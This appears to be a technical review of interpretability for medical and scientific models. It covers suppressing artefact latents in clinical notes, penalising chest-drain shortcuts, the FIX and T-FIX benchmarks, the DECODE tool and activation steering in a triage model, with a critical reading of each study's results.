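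Of the latents that at least one run labelled an artefact, between 44% and 51% passed the test in the third step. These included latents for line breaks, the "(x) yes no" on a form, and made-up dates.

For token t, with activations aₜ and latent strengths zₜⱼ, the subtraction is:

ãₜ = aₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼdⱼ, summed over the latents j in S

If the activations are (3, 4) and an artefact latent with the direction (1, 0) has a strength of 2, the later layers receive (1, 4). Mu and Chen subtract from the original activations instead of using the rebuilt ones, so anything the dictionary did not capture, whether clinical information or part of an artefact, still reaches the later layers.

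The idea comes from concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025 to stop language models from learning unwanted habits, such as gender bias, from their training data. Their method removes whatever lies along an unwanted direction, which would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4) in the example. A person or a language model first chooses the directions by reading the passages in which each candidate is most active and deciding whether it represents the unwanted concept. In nine tests reported in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the method did worse on average than several newer ones at suppressing an unwanted trait while keeping a wanted one, although the uncertainty was large.

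CAST's attribution formula is close to the sensitivity used for the eye scans:

Aⱼ(x) = Σₜ zₜⱼ (∇ₜs · dⱼ)

Here s is the score for death and ∇ₜs is its gradient with respect to the activations of token t. The dot product measures how sensitive the score is to the latent at that token, and zₜⱼ is the latent's strength there. If a latent has strengths of 2 and 1 at two tokens, with sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.3, its attribution is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. Removing the latent should lower the score by about 0.5.

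Mu and Chen checked the formula on 30 notes by actually removing latents. The ranking was almost the same (rank correlation 0.976), but the sizes were off by 38% on average. A clinician can therefore trust the order of the list more than the numbers in it.

### Results with and without CAST

Mu and Chen tested two medical language models, ClinicalBERT (which reads up to 512 tokens at a time) and Clinical-Longformer (up to 4,096). They compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers and with deleting the artefacts from the text before fine-tuning. Each cell gives the AUC, then the F1 score for predicting death at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

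| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832; 0.260 | 0.855; 0.247 | 0.858; 0.296 | 0.838; 0.275 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825; 0.255 | 0.823; 0.224 | 0.843; 0.284 | 0.842; 0.287 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867; 0.176 | 0.857; 0.225 | 0.874; 0.279 | 0.864; 0.204 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856; 0.203 | 0.837; 0.304 | 0.852; 0.304 | 0.853; 0.323 |

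CAST had a significantly higher AUC than ordinary fine-tuning in four of the eight comparisons. Its AUC was slightly lower in three of the four comparisons that used Longformer. A third type of dictionary also helped ClinicalBERT but not Longformer. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant improvement in PR-AUC, which depends more on how well a model identifies the rare deaths.

F1 rose in every row, but it depends on the threshold. When Mu and Chen chose the best threshold for each model on validation data, no gain in F1 was significant. CAST did improve calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities match the actual death rate, and the improvement was significant in seven of the eight comparisons. Calibration matters to a doctor who reads the probability, but rescaling the probabilities after training can improve it with less computation, and the baselines did not include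 this method. GPT-4, an older general-purpose model with no training on the task, had an F1 score of 0.324, about the same as CAST's best.

Deleting the artefacts from the text almost matched CAST where CAST gained most, with an AUC of 0.855 against 0.858. With tuned thresholds, both had an F1 score of 0.300. In the other three rows, deletion gave a lower AUC than ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because headings also help a model interpret the text below them. Deletion is much simpler than CAST, so it is probably worth trying first. But it can't remove a pattern that has no fixed wording, and it doesn't list the concepts behind a prediction.

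The labels do contain useful information. In a further test on ClinicalBERT, Mu and Chen found that suppressing artefact latents improved the predictions, while suppressing the same number of latents related to death made them worse. The pattern of results across models was also similar on 42,548 older notes from the same hospital. The largest gain in AUC there was from 0.803 to 0.828, and Longformer at layer 8 again did slightly worse with CAST. Mu and Chen ran each configuration with a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

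### Labels that no clinician checked

No clinician reviewed the labels, a limitation Mu and Chen acknowledge. They also warn that a feature of the paperwork may carry real clinical information or differ between patient groups, so experts should review the suppressed latents before any clinical use.

The study's examples show what a clinician might catch. One of the latents that pushed predictions most strongly towards death appears in the main results as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The language model's description was only "worsening of existing symptoms or emergence of new symptoms". The sample passage lists a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, and looks like standard advice on when to call a doctor. The name came from a search of diagnosis codes, which also returned a code for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, an unrelated muscle disease. The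 search seems to have matched the idea of worsening and added a disease that the description didn't mention.

Another latent, for "major surgical or invasive procedure", is listed as a clinical concept but is most active on what appears to be a section heading. A third detects a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds. This is a reassuring finding, but the latent pushed predictions towards death more than palliative care did. A doctor would want to ask whether the latent responds to the shorthand of a routine examination, or whether the model has learned something odd about which patients get one.

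The language model labelled between 71% and 80% of all latents as related to death. Because it accepts so many, it will rarely suppress a useful clinical concept, but it will let many artefacts through.

Requiring three runs to agree removes random errors better than systematic ones. If each run wrongly called a clinical latent an artefact 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so for only one clinical latent in 1,000. If the runs instead made the same errors because they misread the same ten passages in the same way, the rate would stay near 10%.

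### Representing a concept and relying on it

CAST removes artefacts from the activations that the later layers receive. Fel and colleagues instead leave a concept in the activations and train the model not to use it. In their example, a model that screens job applications may represent the applicant's gender, which the text reveals, without gender affecting the score.

Let w · a + b be a linear score computed from the network's activations a, and let v be the direction along which the activations change when a concept is present. The network represents the concept if its activations differ along v between inputs with and without it, and the score relies on the concept if w · v is not zero.

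Suppose the first of two activations measures signs of a collapsed lung and the second is 1 if the image shows a chest drain. The drain's direction is v = (0, 1). With weights w = (2, 3), a drain raises the score by 3. With w = (2, 0), it has no effect on the score, but the second activation still records whether a drain is present. Keeping that information is useful if the same network also has to report where tubes and drains are, because erasing it would ruin that task.

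A concept can be easy to find in a network that doesn't use it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, found a latent that was active in 88% of texts describing a conscientious reaction and 10% of texts describing the opposite. Strengthening or weakening it hardly changed what the language model wrote. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), setting one latent to zero increased the error in a particle's estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that were active equally often. An expert who learns only that a model represents chest drains has no reason to object yet. The expert also needs an attribution, which measures how much the model relies on that concept.

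Fel and colleagues add the square of such an attribution to the training loss. One version is the concept-direction penalty from the eye scans and skin lesions. Another multiplies the sensitivity by how much of the concept is present, as CAST's attribution formula does.

Unlike Dreyer and colleagues, who froze the layers below their penalty, Fel and colleagues trained all the layers and recomputed the direction during training, usually every 100 steps. They tested this on a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which every training background matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% with ordinary training to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty.

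They also made the penalty conditional by applying it only to images in which another latent is active. In one test, they trained a golf ball classifier to rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball. When a tee was present, hiding it lowered the "golf ball" score by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered the score by about 7%. Real feedback is often conditional too. For example, a radiologist might say that a shadow should not count if the patient was lying down.

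### When every collapsed lung comes with a drain

The chest-drain problem is hardest to correct when the training data contain no exceptions. Fel and colleagues built such a training set from CheXpert, with 1,152 images, one per patient. Half showed a collapsed lung with a drain, and half showed neither. It is impossible to tell from the labels whether the classifier should detect the collapsed lung or the drain. The test set had 100 patients: 25 with both, 25 with only a collapsed lung, 25 with only a drain, and 25 with neither. The classifier was a linear score on top of a frozen network already trained on chest X-rays.

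The candidate concepts were the 12,288 latents of a sparse autoencoder. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 that best separated images of collapsed lungs from other images. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, score each latent from 0 to 10 using the five training images that most activated it, with the active regions highlighted.

They tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain, and asked whether the latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The model gave 24 latents a score of at least 8. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether the latent marked something that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. The model gave 38 latents a score of at least 8, including 18 of the first 24. The other 20 included heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black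 strip at its edge.

The team then turned the chosen latents into directions. They took 600 other images and ranked them by how active these latents were, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. They treated the top 40% of each group as showing the cue and the bottom 40% as not showing it, and discarded the rest. The difference between the average for images with the cue and the average for those without gave one direction. Because drains enter from either side and at different angles, the team took up to seven more directions from the main ways in which pairs of images differed. Training then penalised the classifier's reliance on these directions.

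Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. Training on data with equal numbers of all four combinations, which is usually the ideal remedy, reached 56.0%. Several forms of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the directions from the language model's choices, and closed most of the gap when they used a single direction computed from real drain labels. The extra directions may have helped because the drain varies, or because the language model had also found other cues.

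With 25 images in a group, one image changes accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error on 56% is about ten points, so "exceeded" is weak evidence of a real difference. Even the ideal remedy misclassifies almost half of the images in its worst group. Methods that erase the cue from the activations also came close to balanced training, as expected when the network is frozen and the score is linear. The experiment therefore supports the language model's choice of concepts more than it supports penalising reliance on a concept instead of erasing it.

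The procedure also depended on human labels, although Fel and colleagues call it "autonomous". The language model had no drain labels, but selecting the 600 images required them, because each group contained equal numbers of images with and without a drain. The team also used drain labels on the validation images to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions. A hospital that didn't know about the drains couldn't select images or choose these settings in this way.

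### A language model in the expert's place

Machine labelling saves clinicians time. At half a minute per latent, a clinician would need about 68 hours to judge all 8,192 latents in a dictionary once, and Mu and Chen needed three judgements of each latent in every dictionary they trained. A language model can also identify cues that nobody asked about, such as the printed text on the X-rays.

Accuracy is less certain. Zhang and colleagues had a language model and three psychologists assess 723 latents that might control a personality trait in generated text, judging whether changing each latent changed the text as expected. The model accepted 286 latents. The psychologists, after discussing their disagreements, accepted 138, including 103 that the model had accepted. The model therefore found three quarters of the latents the psychologists accepted, but they rejected nearly two thirds of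 the ones it chose. If a language model made similar errors when choosing what to suppress, much of what it removed would be useful.

Results on other tasks have been better. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), medical experts who read machine-written descriptions of latents could usually predict where the latents would be active. But a good description isn't enough to decide whether a model should use the concept. "Mentions palliative care" may describe a latent perfectly, and a hospital could still want to exclude that concept from a model meant to find patients whose decline nobody has noticed. The decision depends on what the prediction is for, which experts can't learn from ten passages of the notes. *MedSAE* (2025), which used a medical language model to name latents for chest X-rays, concludes that medical experts still need to check the names.

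Asking a model the same question in different forms can expose some unreliable answers. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (2026) describes asking a language model to choose between two clinical labels for a patient twice, once with the labels in each order. If the model's choice changes with the order, the practitioner knows not to rely on it. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as they could be across the three runs in CAST.

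Some nuisances can be identified without a judge because the data already record them. Witte and colleagues wanted to predict whether prostate cancer would return, without the prediction depending on which scanner produced the image. Using images of the same tissue from two scanners, they trained a classifier on the latents to tell the scanners apart. They then set the latents with the largest weights in the classifier to zero and trained the cancer model on the rest. This improved predictions on images from other sources. Zeroing these latents would be riskier if one scanner had been used mostly for sicker patients, because the latents might then also reflect the disease.

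For everything else, experts can check a machine's answers instead of producing their own. After their comparison, Zhang and colleagues had one psychologist review all the language model's labels and three decide the doubtful cases. Mu and Chen suggest ranking latents by attribution so that clinicians need to review only the few hundred that affect predictions most. That ranking covers only the latents the finished model uses, so it could omit a useful one that the language model had wrongly suppressed. Clinicians would have to review the suppressed latents separately.

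## Supernovae, surgery and medical search: comparing machine-made concepts with experts' own

A language model can name every latent in a large dictionary, but experts can give useful feedback only if the names stand for concepts the experts use. The same is true of concepts that automatic methods form by grouping pixels or words. Researchers have compared both kinds of machine-made concept with human judgement in fields from astronomy to medicine.

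### Three tests of a mapping

Feedback can work only if a feature-to-concept mapping passes three separate tests:

1. The mapping matches the expert's concept. A mapping that treats a chest drain and the ribs behind it as one object fails, because a radiologist would want to comment on them separately.
2. The label describes the feature correctly. If a latent labelled "chest drain" is also active for heart monitor leads, a radiologist who rejects it will remove the leads as well.
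3. The mapping reflects what the model uses. A detector may find every drain in the images although the classifier ignores drains, and feedback about drains would then change nothing.

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. Zhang and colleagues' latent for conscientiousness, for example, matched its label but had little influence on the model's output.

### Organs, light curves and word lists

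Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measured how well automatic groupings match experts' concepts. They define an "expert feature" as a group of related low-level features, such as pixels or words, that fits what experts know about the task. In a photograph of an operation, the pixels that show the gallbladder form an expert feature. An automatic method proposes a set of groups for each input, and the FIXScore rates the whole set:

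FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ aᵢ

Here d is the number of low-level features, and aᵢ is the score of feature i. To get aᵢ, take every group that contains feature i and average their values of ExpertAlign, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a group fits expert knowledge. If no group contains the feature, aᵢ is 0. When outlines of the experts' concepts exist, ExpertAlign is the group's best overlap with any of them:

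ExpertAlign(G) = max over outlines E of |G ∩ E| / |G ∪ E|

The fraction divides the number of pixels that G and E share by the number that lie in at least one of them.

Suppose an image has ten pixels. Pixels 1 to 4 show the gallbladder and pixels 5 to 10 show the liver. A method proposes one group with pixels 1 to 5 and another with pixels 6 to 8. The first group and the gallbladder share four of the five pixels they cover together, so the group's value is 0.8. The second group covers three of the liver's six pixels and nothing else, so its value is 0.5. Pixels 9 and 10 belong to no group and score 0. The FIXScore is the average over all ten pixels, (5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.55.

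The benchmark has six data sets, each with its own version of ExpertAlign.

| Data set | What the model predicts | What makes a group score well |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | Where it is safe to cut | It overlaps with an organ that surgeons outlined |
| Chest X-rays | 14 diseases and abnormalities | It overlaps with one of 14 body parts, such as the heart |
| Supernovae | Which of 14 kinds of object a light source is | Brightness changes steadily, with few gaps in the data |
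| Mass maps (maps of matter in the universe) | Two numbers that describe the universe | It contains only dense clusters or only empty regions |
| Politeness | How polite a message is in one of four languages | Its words resemble one category in a list, such as apologies |
| Emotion | Which of 27 emotions a comment expresses | Its words lie close together on a standard chart of emotions |

The surgery data consist of 1,015 images from videos of gallbladder removals. Damage to the bile duct is a common complication of this operation, and 97% of these injuries happen because surgeons misread what they see. Surgeons therefore look for a clear view of the important structures before taking any irreversible step. The outlines mark the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, a small area between the liver and the bile ducts.

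Nobody has outlined concepts in the supernova data, which are simulated telescope observations. Each source has a series of brightness measurements in several ranges of wavelength. Jin and colleagues worked with astrophysicists on a formula instead:

ExpertAlign(G) = max over wavelengths of p × q

Here p is the share of measurements that lie close to a fitted straight line, and q is the share of time steps that contain data. If nine of ten measurements lie near the line and half of the time steps have data, the value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The formula tends to give a higher value to a stretch of steady fading, for instance, than to one that includes both the rise and the fall of an explosion.

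The chest X-ray outlines have two weaknesses. They come from a trained network, because Jin and colleagues found no data set with both diagnoses and outlines of body parts. They also include only normal anatomy, so a group that traced a chest drain perfectly would get a low score, although a radiologist would recognise the drain at once and might want to comment on it.

### How automatic groupings scored

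Jin and colleagues tried several standard ways to divide images. Quickshift joins similar neighbouring pixels, Watershed treats the image as a landscape and floods it, and Segment Anything is a large model that outlines objects. The clustering method merges regions that a network represents similarly, much like the patch grouping described for basketball photographs. Archipelago looks for regions that influence a network's output together, and CRAFT finds concepts in a network's activations.

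| Grouping method | Surgery | Chest X-rays | Mass maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Random groups | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Quickshift | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Watershed | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Segment Anything | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| CRAFT | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Clustering | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Archipelago | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

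Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods match experts' concepts poorly, and the scores for surgery and chest X-rays are far below 1. But the table also shows a problem with the FIXScore. The best result for surgery came from putting the whole image into one group, which gives a surgeon no information. The score averages over pixels, so a single group can score well if one labelled region fills much of the picture. In the ten-pixel example, the liver covers six pixels, so one group containing all ten would score 0.6, more than the 0.55 for the two more sensible groups.

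For mass maps, random groups did as well as almost any method, so the score can't distinguish good groupings from bad ones. The politeness scores have a similar problem. Random groups of words scored 0.65, and the best method, treating each word separately, scored 0.69. That method also scored highest for emotion, at 0.12.

The supernova scores are more informative. Clustering and Archipelago both scored 0.26, compared with at most 0.06 for equal slices of the series and 0.02 for the whole series. Anyone using the FIXScore should compare a method with random groups and with one large group, and not compare scores between data sets.

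CRAFT may have scored low because the network relies on parts of the image that aren't organs. An accurate description of such a network would match the surgeons' outlines poorly, so the low scores don't show that CRAFT misdescribes it.

### Do written explanations use experts' considerations?

A language model can explain a prediction in words that experts understand, without a separate mapping from pixels or codes. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations rest on the considerations that experts list. It kept five of the FIX tasks, leaving out chest X-rays, and added two medical ones: predicting cardiac arrest from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from emergency records. Each of the seven tasks has 100 examples.

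Ten experts helped write the lists of considerations, which the researchers call criteria. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are at higher risk. An OpenAI research tool drafted each list from the literature, and the experts removed wrong entries, added missing ones and revised until they agreed. Starting from a draft saves the experts time, but they may overlook a consideration that the draft lacks.

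A smaller language model, GPT-5 mini, then scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into single claims.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It rates how well each group reflects its criterion: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

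Each claim gets the highest rating among its groups, or 0 if it belongs to no group, and the final score is the average over the claims. Suppose an explanation for sepsis makes four claims: the patient is 72, has a fever, is breathing fast and seems anxious. The age claim gets 1. Fever and fast breathing together meet a criterion that requires at least two abnormal signs, so each gets 1. Anxiety matches no criterion and gets 0. The score is 3/4 = 0.75. The researchers added the grouping step after experts pointed out that neither fever nor fast breathing would be enough alone.

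The score measures which considerations an explanation mentions, not whether the prediction is right. Under the researchers' rules, "not at risk because the patient is 37" uses the age criterion as fully as "at risk because the patient is 72".

Havaldar and colleagues checked the scoring in two ways. Six of the researchers, doctoral students whom the experts had trained, reviewed 35 explanations. They judged the splitting of claims 94% accurate, the filtering and grouping 87%, and the ratings 92%, counting borderline cases as half right. They agreed with each other only moderately on the last two (about 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims per task in interviews and mostly agreed with the ratings.

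GPT-5 mini gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supports a "Type Ia" supernova, but the astronomers thought it deserved only partial credit because many brief events fade this way. The surgeons agreed that "the unsafe region is at the lower right" deserved no credit because it names a place on the screen instead of an organ. They also found explanations that described tissue that wasn't in the image.

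The table gives the scores of six models from early 2026, when the researchers simply asked for an answer and a short explanation.

| Task | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass maps | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Supernovae | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Politeness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
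| Emotion | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Sepsis | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

No model was best on every task. All six did well on emotion and politeness, where the clues are often single words such as "sorry", and worse on sepsis. Part of the gap may come from the criteria, because an explanation that mentions one abnormal sign gets only partial credit when the criterion requires two. GPT-5 mini has the highest average, about 0.74, but it also did the scoring. Two other scoring models gave broadly similar rankings on the three tasks where the researchers tried them. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves generally didn't help.

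Most correlations between explanation quality and prediction accuracy were small or not statistically significant. Havaldar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't rely on expert reasoning. The models may instead have used some of the experts' considerations without mentioning them, or mentioned considerations they hadn't used. A T-FIX score can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it depends only on the text of the explanation.

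The FIX formula for supernovae also misses several of the criteria. Besides steady trends and unbroken data, the criteria include how much the brightness changes, how long the event lasts, whether it repeats and whether there is a second peak in red light. A straight-line formula captures few of these, so even a grouping with a high FIXScore might give an astronomer little to comment on.

### Predicting where a latent will be active

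Sparse autoencoder latents come with no outlines or criteria, so researchers usually test a latent's description by checking whether someone who reads it can predict which texts will activate the latent. *Explanations that Transfer* applied this test to a medical search engine. Its sparse autoencoder had 3,072 latents, 64 of them active for each text. A small medical language model described each latent after reading ten texts that activated it strongly and two that did not activate it.

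Five medical experts then read 30 descriptions, each with a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the latent was to be active. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the latent was actually active, and were right for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three mistakes, the latent was active when the experts expected it not to be. With so few passages, the true success rate could be between about 73% and 98%.

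The result does not describe a typical latent, because the researchers drew the 30 latents at random from the 60 whose descriptions had scored best in an automatic version of the test, in which a language model made the predictions. That version covered 2,379 latents and had an overall correlation of only 0.44. On five other collections of medical texts, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. The test also left out weak activations by counting a latent as active only if it was among the 20 strongest for a text.

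Selection may not explain the whole gap between 0.44 and 0.81. The automatic judge was a small model, and averaging five experts removes some individual errors. For a fairer estimate, experts would need to judge latents drawn from the full set. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* used a random sample, but its clinicians rated the labels instead of making predictions. None of its 30 labels was completely wrong, but six got 2 or less out of 5 from at least one clinician.

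### When a latent has no clear meaning

A poor prediction score can mean that the description is bad or that the latent has no clear meaning. Practitioners need to know which, because a new description can fix only the first problem. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for telling the two apart and tested it on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. For each latent, the tool shows 20 texts that activate it, descriptions by three language models, and scores for each description.

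The tool's three users were researchers who study the internals of language models, not experts in a field such as medicine. Each spent about two hours assigning latents to five categories.

| Category | Meaning | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the texts | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no common pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
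| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared spelling or word part | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, a little under half of the latents had no clear pattern, and far fewer were meaningful but wrongly described. If that holds for medical models, making latents readable is mostly a matter of training better dictionaries. An expert who rejected a noisy latent would also remove a mixture of unrelated things.

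The counts are rough, however. Each user gave a final category to only about 90 to 105 latents by hand, and a simple classifier labelled the rest based on those judgements. User 2's 1,187 cases of missed syntax were extrapolated from six examples. One of the researchers, helped by a language model, made a separate set of labels for comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the users' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this set and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29, although the set included many difficult cases. The tool's default settings were also meant to roughly balance well-explained latents and the rest, which may partly explain the even split.

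Human judgement still caught noisy latents that automatic scores missed. Using only the scores, Kim, Lee and colleagues identified 10% of the noisy latents in the comparison set and passed 58% of them as well explained. The three users each identified between 67% and 87%. The users were worse than the scores at recognising good descriptions, so a practitioner might use both human judgement and scores.

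The users found it hardest to decide why a description had failed. One said that patterns in spelling were easier to overlook than patterns in meaning. In medical notes, reviewers could therefore miss the artefacts a hospital most wants to find, such as section headings.

Some faults are visible only when two latents are compared. One latent was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The descriptions of both latents were accurate, but a person who wanted to remove the whole pattern would have to find both.

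Reading the machine's descriptions too early also affected users' judgement. One user read the description before the texts, looked for the pattern it named, and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two formed their own view first and did not have this problem. An interface for domain experts could therefore hide the description until the expert has read some of the texts.

### Which concepts decide a search result

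Practitioners usually have to change or remove a latent to find out whether a model uses it. The search engine in *Explanations that Transfer* makes this easier because it ranks passages directly by their latents. It scales each text's vector of latent strengths to the same length, then multiplies each latent's strength in the query by its strength in the passage and adds up the products.

One query was about how kidney stones affect quality of life. The latent for quality of life had a strength of 0.581 in the query and 0.514 in the top passage, so it added 0.581 × 0.514 = 0.299 to the passage's score. It and three other latents made up 77% of the total.

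One of those three was labelled "pandemic impact", although neither the query nor the quoted part of the passage mentions a pandemic. The latent may respond to one thing affecting another. It contributed only about 4% of the score, but it shows that the ranking can depend on a latent with a misleading label. A doctor who told the system to ignore pandemics would slightly lower the score of a good result.

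A failed search shows how such a list could lead to feedback. The query was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients came fourth because it repeatedly mentioned laboratory monitoring, although its strength for "infant health" was zero. The passage with the answer came 23rd; it described blood tests every three months but didn't use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". Of the four latents that most separated the two passages, only "infant health" counted in favour of the one with the answer.

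A doctor who saw these numbers could say that the patient's age should count more, and a practitioner could then increase the weight of the latent for age in the sum. The researchers did not test such changes. Ranking by latents raised ranking quality from 53.1 to 57.1 out of 100 on the training collection but lowered it on all five others, for example from 77.2 to 68.8 on one drawn from medical articles.

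## Medical triage: correcting errors by changing concepts

Replacing wrong concept values made the knee model's grades more accurate without retraining, and raising the weight of "infant health" in the search engine would not need retraining either. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar changes can correct a language model that misses dangerous situations in medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. They conclude that current methods correct only a minority of the errors, even though the model's activations separate dangerous from harmless cases almost perfectly.

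### 400 cases and two models

A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those describe a hazard. The other 200 are anonymised messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 describe a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case and settled disagreements by consensus. The 144 hazards range from allergic shock and suicide risk to skipped prescriptions and breaches of privacy.

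The models had to decide whether each case contained a clinical hazard and recommend an action. They answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "same day".

Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the 144 hazards and raised false alarms in 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck, caught 51 hazards and raised 78 false alarms.

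### Four methods

Basu and colleagues tried one method on Steerling and three on Qwen:

- **Overriding concepts.** For each case, they selected the 20 Steerling concepts whose average activation differed most between caught and missed hazards, leaving out the case itself. They then fixed these concepts at a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present) while the model wrote its answer.
- **Clamping latents.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Qwen's middle layers and looked for latents associated with hazards. They held the top 20 at their average strength in caught hazards, or at twice that.
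- **Activation patching.** They converted the activations at each layer into a ranking of possible next words, a technique called the logit lens. At layer 22, where the ranks of words such as "emergency" differed most between caught and missed hazards, they shifted the activations towards those of caught hazards.
- **Probing and steering.** They trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer to separate hazards from harmless cases. At layer 23, where it did best, they again shifted the activations towards those of caught hazards.

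The last two methods make nearly the same change, one layer apart:

a′ = a + αd, where d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here a is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, m₁ is its average for caught hazards, m₀ is its average for missed ones, and α is the strength of the shift. The shift uses the difference of means, as in the eye scans, scaled to length 1, so similar results from the two methods are not independent evidence.

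The table shows how many misses each change fixed and how many correct detections it broke. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written hazards.

| Model and change | Misses fixed | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high value seen in caught hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
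| Qwen: hazard latents clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Only the strong shifts helped more than they harmed. At α = 5, they also did better than shifts in a random direction, but the team ran out of computing time to test this at α = 10. Even the best setting left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected.

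It is hard to judge how useful the 19 corrections are because Basu and colleagues don't report the number of new false alarms for any of the changes. A shift that makes the model recommend urgent care more often would fix misses but also flag harmless messages. Of the real messages, 6% contained a hazard, or about 60 in every 1,000. A net gain of 15 in 144 would catch about six more of those 60, while a rise of only one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would add about nine false alarms. The team also computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, which may overstate the result.

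### Does the model represent the hazard?

The probe at layer 23 had an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract from this the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen's answers caught, and call the difference of 53 percentage points a "knowledge-action gap". However, an AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, while the share of hazards caught depends on the model's threshold for reporting a hazard. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe was right in 96% of cases and Qwen's answers in 70%.

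The way the team assembled the cases may explain part of the remaining gap. Physicians wrote 92% of the hazards, while 73% of the harmless cases are real messages. A rule that labelled only the physician-written cases as hazards would be right 80% of the time, more often than Qwen's answers, and would have an AUC of 0.83. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise physicians' prose, much as an X-ray classifier learns to recognise chest drains. Its AUC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the network has done little processing, so the probe can probably get most of the answer from the choice of words. Testing it on the physician-written cases alone would show how much of its success depends on the source.

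The probe also had the advantage of training on several hundred labelled cases, from which it learned what these physicians count as a hazard, including privacy problems. Qwen had only a short instruction that mentioned "any clinical hazard requiring action". A model can represent everything relevant about a message and still classify it differently from the physicians.

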